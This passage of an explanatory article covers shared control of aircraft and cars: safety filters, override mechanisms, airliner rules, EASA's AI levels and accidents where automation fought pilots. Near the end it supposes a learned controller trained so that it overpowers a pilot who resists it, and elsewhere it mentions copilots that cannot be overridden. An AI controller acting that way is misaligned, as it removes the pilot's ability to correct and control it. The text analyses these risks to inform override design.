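Singletary and colleagues report success in all the tests, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter started to act relatively far above the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bounced gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A steeper rise in w would reduce the bouncing but take more authority from the pilot. The team accepted the bouncing to preserve the pilot's authority.

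### One filter for pilots and learned controllers

A safety filter can check a command regardless of its source, so the same program can supervise a pilot, a learned controller or an arbitration rule that combines them. In the last case, the filter should come after the arbitration rule so that it also catches dangerous averages like the one at the tree.

This arrangement, which engineers call *runtime assurance*, is attractive because they only have to prove that the filter and its backup manoeuvre are safe, not the neural network. Singletary and colleagues say that Guardrails can also supervise AI flight controllers, and such a controller can fly the X-62, but a person flew in all their tests. A learned controller might behave differently from a test pilot. If its training rewarded speed, for instance, it could fly constantly along the limits, and any error in the filter would matter much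 more often.

A filter also protects only against the dangers its limits cover. In some of the F-16 tests, the jet lost speed rapidly while staying inside the limits being tested, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). A filter would not stop a learned controller from landing on the wrong platform if the landing itself were safe.

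The guarantee also depends on how well the filter's model matches the aircraft. In the descent example, the filter allows 30 metres per second because it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². If the real figure is 4, the aircraft reaches its minimum height while still descending at

√(30² − 2 · 4 · 90) = 13 metres per second.

Even if the deceleration is right, a half-second delay before it begins lowers the true limit to about 27.6 metres per second. The Guardrails model treated the F-16 as a single point, left out wind and simplified how the aircraft responded to commands. The g-force exceeded its limit because the aircraft's real response was more complicated. Designers can add margins for such errors, but larger margins make the filter intervene earlier.

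Sensors matter as much as the model. If the altimeter reads 90 metres when there are only 80 to spare, the filter in the example allows a descent that needs 10 metres more than the aircraft has. False sensor data can also make a filter veto good commands and cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Missing data can disable the filter. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system relies on data from the mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

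### Learning how much room is left

For some machines, nobody has a good enough model to calculate the remaining margin. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, trained a neural network to estimate it for a racing car in Assetto Corsa, a realistic driving simulator. (This is a different Oh from the author of the dissertation on policy blending.)

Their safety margin, g, is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. The network learns

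Q(s, a) = min(g(s), best Q available in the next situation).

Reddy's action value adds up future rewards, but this one depends only on the worst future moment. A Q of 7 metres means that if the driver takes action a now and the safest possible actions afterwards, the car will always have at least 7 metres of room. V is the highest Q available in the current situation. If V falls below zero, the car cannot avoid crashing or leaving the track.

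The filter then looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(s, u) ≥ k · V(s),

where k is a fraction that Oh and colleagues set to 0.7. If the best command would keep 10 metres of room, the driver's command passes as long as it keeps 7. At the next step the limit could be 4.9 metres, then 3.4, but it never goes below zero. The system makes 30 decisions a second, so the margin can still shrink from 10 metres to less than 30 centimetres in a third of a second. The filter slows the approach to the limit without keeping the driver far from it.

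If the values are exact, this rule keeps the car safe indefinitely. A learned network only approximates them, and Oh and colleagues make no formal claim about how accurate theirs is. They trained it for three weeks, often starting from dangerous situations so that it would learn what happens near the limit. Even so, errors in its estimates made safety unsatisfactory when the system searched every possible command for the closest one that passed.

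They trained a second network as a fallback driver that always takes the safest action it can. The filter checks 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the fallback's, then executes the passing command nearest the driver's. The result is therefore a blend with the smallest w that passes. Like Guardrails, the filter can remove part of a harmless turn along with a dangerous descent.

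### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent. Everyone drove alone for five minutes, in an assigned mode for ten, and alone again for five. In the middle session, 29 people had the new filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had no help, though all of them knew they might be getting some. Arrows on the screen showed how the filters changed the driver's commands.

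The table compares the new filter with a last-resort filter that used the same networks. The last-resort filter did not change the driver's inputs until V reached zero, then gave full control to the fallback driver.

| | New filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |

Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than drivers without help, but the number of collisions with the other car did not differ significantly. The new filter's safety record also did not differ significantly from the last-resort filter's, so the study doesn't show that intervening earlier prevented more accidents.

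Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, even though the new filter intervened more often. They also found the driving smoother and were more satisfied. Drivers without help felt most in control, but not significantly more than those with the new filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that their new filter doesn't compromise people's sense of control, but each group had fewer than 30 people, which could be too few to detect a modest loss.

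The two filters differed both in when they acted and in how closely they followed the driver's command, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered. Oh and colleagues varied the timing separately by changing k, but with a program driving the car instead of a person. Higher values of k, which make the filter act earlier, gave a smoother ride but changed the program's commands more. Testing a filter with k at zero on people would help separate the two effects, because it would act late but still keep as much of the command as possible.

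### Late vetoes or early limits?

Late vetoes are easiest to justify when skilled pilots have good reasons to fly close to danger. Fighter pilots train by diving towards the ground and manoeuvring near other aircraft, so an early limit would interfere with routine training. AFRL argues that Auto ICAS, a related system that also prevents mid-air collisions, allows pilots to practise close combat at full intensity because it waits until the last possible instant to intervene.

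Waiting leaves little room for error, however. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 40 m/s and can decelerate at up to 5 m/s². A last-moment filter starts to act 160 metres above the minimum height and brakes as hard as possible for 8 seconds. A gentler filter that uses half that deceleration starts at 320 metres and takes 16 seconds. If the aircraft can manage only 4 m/s², the gentler filter still stops it in time, but with the last-moment filter it is still descending at about 18 m/s when it reaches the minimum height. This matters particularly for a learned filter, since its estimate of the remaining room may be wrong by an unknown amount.

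The gentler filter would also interrupt every pilot who planned to start slowing down at 200 metres. These interruptions may be acceptable at a geofence or height limit, where a pilot might want to fly along the boundary for minutes and a sudden escape manoeuvre would be disruptive. They are harder to justify when the job requires flying close to the hazard.

Early help may also stop people from learning. In the last session of the racing study, when everyone drove without a filter again, average lap times got worse for both groups that had used one, while the unaided group kept improving. The differences were not significant, and they appeared with the late filter as well as the early one. Still, a pilot used to a filter that always slows the descent in time may not slow down in an aircraft without one.

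Designers can set separate thresholds for warning the pilot and for refusing a command. Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter needs to act, without taking away any control. In an aircraft, the stick could start to resist at 320 metres, and a hard veto could follow at 160 metres plus a margin for errors in the model. A pilot with a reason to continue could push through the resistance until the veto, which would still apply if the pilot were unconscious.

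## How does a pilot override the controller?

A pilot who pushes through the stick's resistance gets the path they want, but the controller stays engaged and may steer back as soon as the pilot lets go. A designer has to decide which actions count as an override and what the controller does afterwards. It can disconnect until someone switches it on again, stand by and compute commands without sending them until the pilot re-engages it, or resume when the pilot releases the controls.

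Regulators have written detailed guidance on these choices for airliner autopilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) defines an override as an action meant to oppose or change what an automatic function is doing without first disengaging it. Eraslan and colleagues also count switching the automation off as an override.

### Pushing past a threshold

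Many autopilots disconnect when the pilot pushes or pulls hard enough on the controls. Under FAA guidance, the force should be large enough to show that the pilot means to overpower the autopilot. Bumping the column while getting into the seat shouldn't disconnect it. The guidance gives 25 pounds (111 newtons) at the control column or wheel as a suitable level on some aircraft, except during approaches.

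The FAA has allowed some aircraft to require more force to disconnect the autopilot during approach, landing and go-around, to reduce accidental disconnections. An unnoticed disconnection is particularly dangerous near the ground, but so is a pilot's failure to apply enough force when trying to take over.

The force needed to disconnect the autopilot can differ from the force needed to move the elevator against it. Suppose 10 pounds moves the elevator and 25 pounds disconnects the autopilot. A pilot who pulls with 18 pounds then moves the elevator while the autopilot is still engaged and opposing the pull.

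Overriding an autopilot can cause problems with the *trim*, a slow adjustment that relieves the pilot of holding a steady force on the controls. If the pilot pulls up gently while the autopilot is set to hold altitude, the autopilot may trim the nose down to oppose the pull. When the autopilot later disconnects, the pilot suddenly has an aircraft trimmed to descend. The FAA's guidance gives this as an example of what a design must avoid.

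A force threshold set for a heavy control column may never be reached on a light stick. With guidance capped at 15 newtons, the pilot in the earlier example needed only 25 newtons to overrule the controller, far below a threshold of 111 newtons. The FAA notes that sidesticks may need different values.

The guidance also permits autopilots that never disconnect in response to force, as long as neither a long push nor a sudden release creates a hazard. A pilot might push against the autopilot to follow an urgent collision-avoidance instruction to climb or descend away from another aircraft. If the autopilot returned to its old altitude as soon as the pilot let go, it could fly back towards that aircraft.

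Reddy's landing copilot resumed control as soon as the pilot released the keys, so a pilot who paused to think also handed the drone back to the copilot. A designer could make the controller wait a few seconds before it resumes, or require the pilot to confirm first.

### A long, gentle push

A pilot may also disagree with the controller for a long time without ever pushing hard. The FAA's guidance describes small, slow forces that a pilot applies by accident, or deliberately to "assist" the autopilot with a manoeuvre. A system could detect them by adding up the disagreement over time:

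D = running total of (|force| − F₀) × time, never falling below zero

The controller gives up authority when D reaches a limit. With F₀ at 5 newtons and a limit of 40 newton-seconds, a steady push of 15 newtons triggers the override after 4 seconds, and a push of 45 newtons triggers it after 1 second. A hand resting on the stick with 4 newtons of force never triggers it.

The same rule can miss repeated nudges on the stick. If the pilot pushes with 15 newtons for 2 seconds, D rises to 20. D then falls back to zero if the pilot relaxes for 4 seconds, so the pilot could repeat this indefinitely without triggering the override. A pilot who only wants to help the controller round a corner may also switch it off by accident.

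A controller can also give the pilot more authority without disconnecting. The H-mode did this by softening its guidance in response to a sustained push. Eraslan and colleagues also cite a haptic system that adjusts its authority according to how firmly the user grips the control.

Disagreement is harder to measure when a learned controller uses the pilot's command as an input. The controller may change its own command as soon as the pilot pushes, so the two commands briefly match and D stops rising. If the controller returns to its old plan a moment later, the pilot has to start again.

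### The disconnect button

If the pilot overrides the controller with a button, the system doesn't have to interpret whether a push on the controls was meant as an override. US rules for airliners require a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on each control wheel or its equivalent. Under FAA guidance, pilots should be able to find this control without looking and press it without changing their grip. They must also be able to use it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers.

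After a pilot presses the button to disconnect the autopilot, it stays off until a pilot engages it again. A light and a distinctive sound warn both pilots, because one of them now has to fly by hand. A design may let the pilot silence the sound by pressing the same button again.

Pilots can press the button by mistake when reaching for a nearby radio or trim switch, and under the guidance, designers should minimise that risk. Pilots may also fail to reach the button when the wheel is turned a long way or they are pulling hard, so designers have to consider whether the pilot could use the other hand.

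The disconnect button can also fail. If the safety assessment calls for a backup, the FAA has accepted a separate off switch, a disconnect bar on the autopilot's control panel, or the trim switch on the control wheel. It doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker. The Airbus priority button handles conflicting inputs from two pilots by letting one pilot cut out the other's stick.

On a remotely flown drone, the button press also has to reach the aircraft by radio. If the link drops, pressing the button has no effect and the controller keeps flying. The drone therefore needs its own rule for a lost link, such as hovering or flying home.

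### Moving the thrust levers

Engine power usually has its own automatic function, called autothrust. The pilot can disconnect it with a separate switch on the thrust levers or override it by moving the levers. Under FAA guidance, overriding it should take only one hand and shouldn't cause an abrupt change of pitch or an uncontrolled change of thrust.

When a pilot adds power by pushing the thrust levers forward, the autothrust's response depends on the aircraft. It may stay engaged and could reduce power again when the pilot lets go. Or it may disconnect, and a pilot who misses the alert may assume that it is still controlling the speed. Accidentally bumping the levers shouldn't be enough to disconnect it.

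Pilots can also reach for the wrong button. According to the FAA, pilots changing to a different type of aircraft have confused the autothrust disconnect button, which gives them manual control of thrust, with the button that makes the automation set take-off or go-around power.

Separate switches can cause a problem for a learned controller that commands both pitch and thrust, because the pilot may override only one. Suppose the controller has learned to descend by lowering the nose and reducing power together. If the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward while the controller keeps lowering the nose, the aircraft gains speed that the pilot didn't intend and the controller wasn't targeting. FAA guidance already forbids combinations in which the elevator and the autothrust both control speed. A designer could make an override of either control release both, or train the controller on flights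 in which the pilot takes over only one.

### Why the command jumps

Suppose the controller is holding the elevator 4° up while the pilot's stick, which doesn't move with it, is centred. When the controller disconnects, the command falls from 4° to 0° in one step and the nose drops, although the pilot hasn't moved the stick. *Bumpless transfer* prevents this by making the incoming party's command match the outgoing party's at handover.

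If a motor moves the stick as the controller flies, the pilot's hand is already in the right place. Otherwise, the system can start from the old command and let the difference fade:

u = u_new + (u_old − u_new at handover) · e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the handover and τ sets how quickly the difference fades. With τ at 0.5 seconds, 1.5° of the 4° remains after half a second and about 0.5° after one second.

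A fade makes a routine handover smoother but delays an emergency one. If a faulty controller commands 10° down and the pilot takes over with 10° up, the elevator has reached only 2.6° up after half a second. Designers might therefore use a long fade when the controller takes over and a very short one, or none, when the pilot takes over.

Fading from the pilot's command to the controller's can also point the aircraft at an obstacle that both would avoid. If the pilot is steering 20° left of a tree and hands over to a controller that would steer 20° right of it, the heading sweeps across the trunk during the fade. The controller therefore has to plan from the aircraft's current direction of travel, as well as match the last command.

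Many conventional controllers keep a running total of past errors, which helps them remove small, persistent ones. Suppose the pilot flies 3 metres above the controller's target height for 20 seconds, and the controller adds 0.1° of down elevator for every metre of error each second. The total reaches 6° of down elevator by the time the controller takes over, and the aircraft dives. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the total while the pilot flies, so that the controller's output equals the command the aircraft is receiving.

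Some learned controllers have memory too. Backman's copilot for the real drone used earlier moments to infer which platform the pilot wanted. In general, such a network works like this at every step:

new memory = f(old memory, current readings, last command)

next command = g(new memory)

If the program pauses the network while the pilot flies alone, the network's memory still describes the flight before the handover. When it resumes after half a minute, it might steer for a platform that the pilot has abandoned. The network therefore has to keep running while the pilot flies. It also has to receive the command that the aircraft executed, because its own unused suggestion would give it a false history.

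This keeps the memory up to date but doesn't guarantee a matching command. An engineer can solve for the one running total that gives the right output, but a network's memory may contain hundreds of numbers, and many combinations of them would produce the same command now but different commands a second later. The practical solution is to leave the memory alone and fade the output. The pilot may also have flown in a way that the network's training didn't cover, so that training should include handovers at unexpected moments.

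Matching can't help when the controller has been countering a steady load without the pilot knowing. The FAA describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally at the limit of its authority for a long time while the crew was unaware. With ice on one wing, for example, the autopilot may hold a large roll command to keep the aircraft level. When it disconnects, the aircraft rolls, and a fade only makes the roll start more slowly. The FAA asks for an alert before the autopilot disconnects, which it calls "bark before bite", and prefers that the autopilot stay engaged in the meantime.

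Eraslan and colleagues similarly criticize autopilots that disconnect when they become ineffective, because the pilot gets the aircraft back at the worst possible time. The pilot then has to understand the situation as well as take control, and Eraslan and colleagues cite other researchers who try to make the transfer bumpless with a more informative display.

### What airliner rules require

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current US rule for new airliner designs and significant changes to existing ones. eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, a continuously updated online version of the rule (14 CFR 25.1329), includes these requirements:

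- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.
- The crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while autothrust is on, and autothrust may not create a potential hazard when they do.
- In normal conditions, disconnecting may cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance well within the crew's abilities that doesn't significantly reduce safety margins.
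- In rare or abnormal conditions, the disturbance may be "significant" and could even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it may not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
- The manufacturer must assess what would happen if the autopilot or autothrust failed to disengage on command.

The rule therefore doesn't require an autopilot to disconnect when the pilot pushes. The 25-pound example comes from the 2014 guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply.

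Europe's equivalent is CS 25.1329. The US and Europe have tried to keep their requirements aligned. The FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update* set out a joint review of the older US and European rules and the guidance for each.

The US rule does not depend on how an autopilot computes its commands, so a learned one in an airliner would have to meet it too. If the override depended on the network, the hardest requirement to meet would be the assessment of a failure to disengage. A learned copilot might be trained to give way when the pilot insists, but this learned behaviour may fail in an unfamiliar situation. A switch placed between the network and the aircraft works regardless of what the network computes, and engineers can test it separately.

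### EASA's levels of human–AI teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the autopilot rules by classifying AI systems according to how much authority they have. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, uses these levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B: assistance | Supplies information or helps with a choice | Takes every decision and action |
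| 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | Can choose and carry out actions automatically | Oversees the system and can override it at any time |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely and safeguards the system |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the framework, distinguishes 2A, where the AI helps a person reach their own goal, from 2B, where the AI and the person share a goal and an understanding of the situation.

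Most of the copilots in shared-control research would fall under Level 2 because they change commands by themselves while a person flies, but many lack the pilot override that Level 2 also requires. Schaff and Walter's residual copilot could cancel any command the pilot gave, so the pilot would have needed a separate way to switch it off. A learned safety filter with final control over commands wouldn't meet the requirement either, since it is designed to block some commands even when the pilot insists. Letting the pilot bypass the filter would meet the requirement, but would also let a disoriented pilot fly into the ground. Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it despite that risk.

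Under Issue 2, EASA would also initially not accept machine learning in parts that need either of the two highest levels of software and hardware assurance, which normally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. That would exclude a learned controller with unrestricted command of an airliner's control surfaces. Issue 2 leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition, so it has no detailed guidance for copilots like Reddy's or Backman's.

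EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal includes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a person. That system would then hold the power to intervene and would need its own rules for when to act.

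EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

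Both the notice and Issue 03 were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The power to override "at any time" is therefore part of a definition in guidance, not yet a binding requirement for certifying learned copilots. EASA also told the regulators that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggested asking applicants how they handle alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

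That last question matters most for a pilot who has been watching a reliable system for hours. In the World Economic Forum commentary *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi warns that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it. Yi proposes treating every handover as a "governed event" and recording the decisions around it, so that investigators can establish who was in control.

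### What AI flight systems do now

The FAA's public position on AI in the cockpit is less developed than its position on autopilots. A summary published with Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, describes the agency as supportive of AI, but the summary's one concrete example is a plan to use AI in air traffic control by 2028. That example gives manufacturers little guidance on how a pilot should be able to override a learned controller. For airliners, the existing autopilot rule is a much clearer guide.

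Siff found more than a dozen companies working on AI for the cockpit. Their systems differ greatly in how much authority they have. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards such as other aircraft. If such a system only informs the pilot, the pilot has no command to override and can ignore a false alarm.

CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, from May 2026, describes a demonstration in which Merlin Labs' system flew a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engined aircraft registered as experimental. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to its new course. The system later flew the approach in a slight crosswind, all the way to touchdown.

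The test pilot approved the turn and then kept his hands off the controls while the Merlin system flew it. The pilot and the system alternated control, as in NASA's haptic system, where the pilot pulled a trigger to start each section of the route. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the Merlin system averages the pilot's commands with its own or corrects them while the pilot is flying, so the demonstration isn't evidence that blending or residual control works in a real cockpit.

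Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights, but the system still needs FAA certification. The company also has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the technology to C-130 cargo aircraft.

CNN reports how the pilot gives the Merlin system permission to act, but not how he would take back control. A spoken word is a reasonable way to approve a turn, since the pilot can safely repeat it if the system doesn't recognize it the first time. It would be a poor way to stop a turn close to the ground, where the pilot needs a control that works on the first attempt.

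## What happens when pilot and controller fight each other?

A *conflict* is a period in which pilot and controller push towards incompatible outcomes. By the time the pilot overrides the controller, the two may have built up large opposing commands. The override removes only the controller's command and leaves the pilot's, so it can come too late even if it works on the first attempt.

### A stalemate that looks like calm

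Suppose an aircraft can move only along a line. The pilot is aiming for position +1 and the controller for −1. Each command grows at a rate equal to its own side's error, and the aircraft's speed is the sum of the two commands:

rate of change of u_pilot = 1 − x

rate of change of u_controller = −1 − x

speed = u_pilot + u_controller

The aircraft starts at rest at x = 0. The pilot's command rises by 1 every second and the controller's falls by 1, so their sum stays at zero and the aircraft doesn't move. After ten seconds the commands are +10 and −10, but someone watching only the aircraft would see nothing wrong.

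If the pilot disconnects the controller, nothing opposes the pilot's +10 command. The aircraft passes the pilot's target a tenth of a second later and reaches about +11 before the pilot's command falls back to zero. A pilot flying alone from the start would have gone no further than +2. The aircraft overshoots in both cases because the example has no damping. Fading out the controller's command over half a second would soften the start of the movement, but the pilot's command would still be close to +10.

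Real pilots and controllers can both build up commands like this. A pilot who gets no response tends to push harder, and many conventional controllers keep a running total of past errors. An autopilot can also trim the aircraft against the pilot's input, and that trim remains after the autopilot disconnects.

### Elevator against stabiliser

Two surfaces on the tail mainly control whether an airliner's nose goes up or down. The hinged *elevator* responds quickly to the control column. The larger *stabiliser* in front of it moves slowly to adjust the trim. On some Airbus A300s and A310s of the early 1990s, a pilot could push the elevator one way while the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way.

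NTSB (1994), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA, explains how this happened. Above 1,500 feet, a force of about 33 pounds (147 newtons) on the column disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force on the column could disconnect it. If the pilot pushed against it, the autopilot moved the stabiliser in the opposite direction to the elevator.

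In February 1991, an Interflug A310 with 109 people on board was going around at Moscow when the captain pushed the column forward to reduce the climb. The autopilot was still on and trimmed the nose up. The aircraft pitched up steeply and climbed through 1,500 feet, where the force on the column disconnected the autopilot. The override had worked as designed, but it left the stabiliser where the autopilot had put it, and the crew didn't know. The aircraft pitched up severely twice more, nearly stalling each time, before the crew regained control with nobody hurt.

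China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R, crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode. The table follows the timeline in Japan's official account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

| Seconds after the lever | What happened |
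|---|---|
| 13 | One of the pilots engaged both autopilots, which started in go-around mode while the first officer was pushing the nose down |
| 15 | The stabiliser began to move nose-up from −5.3° |
| 32 | The stabiliser reached −12.3° |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots |
| 46 | He told the captain, "I still cannot push it down" |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling began to increase thrust |
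| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing |
| 66 | The captain began a go-around and the stabiliser started to move back |
| 81 | The nose reached 52.6° above the horizon |
| 100 | The aircraft hit the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew had several ways to override the autopilot, but none solved the problem in time. Pushing the column couldn't disconnect the autopilot in that mode at that height. The first officer apparently pressed the trim switches on his control wheel three times, but they did nothing while the autopilots were engaged. The captain twice pointed out that the aircraft was still in go-around mode, but leaving that mode required selecting new modes for both horizontal and vertical flight. Pressing the landing-mode button alone had no effect.

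The disconnect button at Nagoya did work, 29 seconds after the stabiliser began to move. But disconnecting left the autopilot's built-up command in place, as a stabiliser trimmed fully nose-up, rather than the pilot's as in the opening example. The extra thrust also pushed the nose up, and according to the NTSB's letter, full nose-down elevator couldn't overcome the two together. Once the captain began trimming, the stabiliser took 16 seconds to return to −7.4°, and by then the aircraft had stalled.

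Airbus had issued a modification in June 1993 that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in these modes by pushing the column, but only above 400 feet. China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The NTSB considered even the modified design risky, because the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit below 400 feet, and recommended a disconnect that worked at any height. According to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines*, the final Japanese report blamed the design of the flight-control computers as well as pilot error and poor training.

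### Automation that undid the pilots' corrections

In December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines, which began to surge (the airflow through them repeatedly broke down). Reducing thrust can stop a surge, so the captain pulled back the right thrust lever. An automatic function then increased the thrust. It was designed to restore power if an engine failed during a climb at reduced thrust. The surging got worse and both engines failed, but the captain landed in a field and all 129 people aboard survived. The pilots could have disconnected the autothrottle, but neither they nor their airline knew that this function existed.

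The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each flight activated MCAS, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could stop MCAS and reverse its trim with a switch on the control column, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switch. On the first flight, Lion Air 610, this happened more than 20 times.

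Pulling the column back didn't stop MCAS either, because MCAS bypassed the 737 MAX's switches that cut off the trim when the pilot moved the column against it. In its letter about Nagoya, the NTSB had listed such switches as one of the protections on Boeing and Douglas aircraft. A separate pair of switches cut electrical power to the trim, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own trim switches. The crew of the second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, used them but then couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

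None of these five flights involved a learned controller. Engineers had written the rules that defeated the pilots, and someone with the right documents could have predicted what the automation would do. A neural network's behavior would be harder to predict.

### Different goals and different timing

Pilot and controller can fight even when they have the same goal. A framework by Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016) separates conflicts by whether they arise from awareness of the situation, decisions or the execution of those decisions. In front of the tree, the controller might not have detected the trunk. It might have detected the trunk but chosen to go right when the pilot chose left. Or both might choose left, with the controller starting to turn half a second earlier.

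*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues, 2022) compared the last two cases using a simulated driver. The driver had to overtake another car while a motor applied up to 5 newton-metres (N·m) of torque to the steering wheel. In the goal conflict, the driver steered to overtake while the assistance steered to stay in lane. In the trajectory conflict, both steered to overtake, but the assistance responded after 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.1 for the driver, and corrected errors 1.5 times as strongly as the driver did.

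The researchers simulated a tense driver and a relaxed one, matching their arms to measurements from people. The table shows the load on the right shoulder, which is how far its effort departed from normal, added up over 20 seconds.

| | Tense driver (N·m·s) | Relaxed driver (N·m·s) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 27.0 | 18.1 |
| Assistance in agreement | 15.3 | 4.1 |
| Trajectory conflict | 45.4 | 19.6 |
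| Goal conflict | 119.0 | 88.3 |

The peak force on the relaxed driver's right hand was 4.2 newtons when the assistance agreed with the driver and 30.1 newtons in the goal conflict. The motor reached its 5 N·m limit in the trajectory conflict too, so maximum torque doesn't necessarily indicate a goal conflict.

The goal conflict also produced the largest steering error, 0.64 metres, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this was the relaxed or the tense driver. The trajectory conflict produced the smallest errors, 0.19 metres for the tense driver and 0.11 for the relaxed one, compared with 0.25 for both when the assistance did not conflict with the driver. A controller can therefore make steering more accurate but also more tiring, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss the conflict.

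These results come from a model with a fixed arm stiffness, whereas real drivers stiffen and relax as they drive. The results also depend on how workload is measured. The relaxed driver in the goal conflict had the lowest total effort at the shoulder in the study, but one of the highest loads in the table.

Fitting the guidance to each person should reduce conflicts over trajectory. In a study by De Jonge and colleagues, cited by Mbanisi and colleagues, doing so reduced both these conflicts and the forces between operator and controller. In the simulation, a perfect fit would cut the tense driver's load from 45.4 to 15.3, but it would also lose the more accurate steering that came with the stronger corrections.

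Matching a controller more closely to the pilot's usual behaviour wouldn't resolve a conflict over goals. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, describe earlier findings that guidance towards the centre of a lane can increase collisions when there is an obstacle in the lane. A controller that had learned a driver's usual path perfectly would pull just as firmly towards the obstacle, because the usual path goes through it.

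Wang and colleagues also modelled how much drivers resist guidance. In simplified form,

driver's torque = torque from the driver's own steering − K · guidance torque,

where K runs from 0 (the driver accepts all the guidance) to 1 (the driver cancels it). If K is 0.3 and the guidance applies 2 N·m, the driver cancels 0.6 N·m of it. The researchers fitted the model to 14 men in a driving simulator. The average fit to their measured torque was 76% without guidance and 69% with it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the complicated interaction between driver and guidance. This is bad news for anyone training a copilot with a simulated pilot, since people were harder to model when they shared control.

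### When both sides adapt

K can change over time. A pilot who loses trust in a controller may resist it more, and a learned controller that is still training may learn to push harder in response. If its reward depends on how close the aircraft stays to the controller's target, training can favour whatever strength overcomes the pilot.

Suppose the pilot and controller pull a stick towards +1 and −1 like two springs, with stiffnesses k_pilot and k_controller. The stick settles at

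x = (k_pilot − k_controller) / (k_pilot + k_controller).

Suppose the pilot and the controller each act on the stick like a spring, the pilot pulling it toward +1 and the controller toward −1. With equal stiffnesses, the stick stays at 0. To move it to +0.2, the pilot needs 1.5 times the controller's stiffness. To move it back to −0.2, the controller then needs 1.5 times the pilot's. If they keep taking turns, ten turns raise the stiffness to about 58 times its starting value, while the stick only moves back and forth between +0.2 and −0.2. The pilot's arm will eventually reach its limit, and if the motor is stronger, the controller can then keep the stick on its side of 0.

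Adaptation can also cause trouble when the pilot and controller have the same goal. Suppose a drone is 10 metres to the right of its path and each side commands the whole correction. The drone moves 20 metres and ends up 10 metres to the left. If each side adapts as if it alone caused the overshoot, it reduces its next correction to zero and the drone stays where it is. Each side then compensates for the whole shortfall by returning to a full correction. If each had adjusted only half as much, both would have settled on half the correction, which is the right amount.

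These calculations show that an arms race or an oscillation is possible, not that it is common. Most of the learned copilots tested with people had finished training beforehand, so only the person could adapt. When Backman's pilots got used to a trained copilot, they became more careless instead of pushing harder against it.

A small driving experiment looked for adaptation on both sides. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, used a sensor band on the forearm to estimate how tightly drivers gripped the wheel. In one mode, the guidance weakened as the grip tightened:

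guidance strength = 1 − grip / maximum grip

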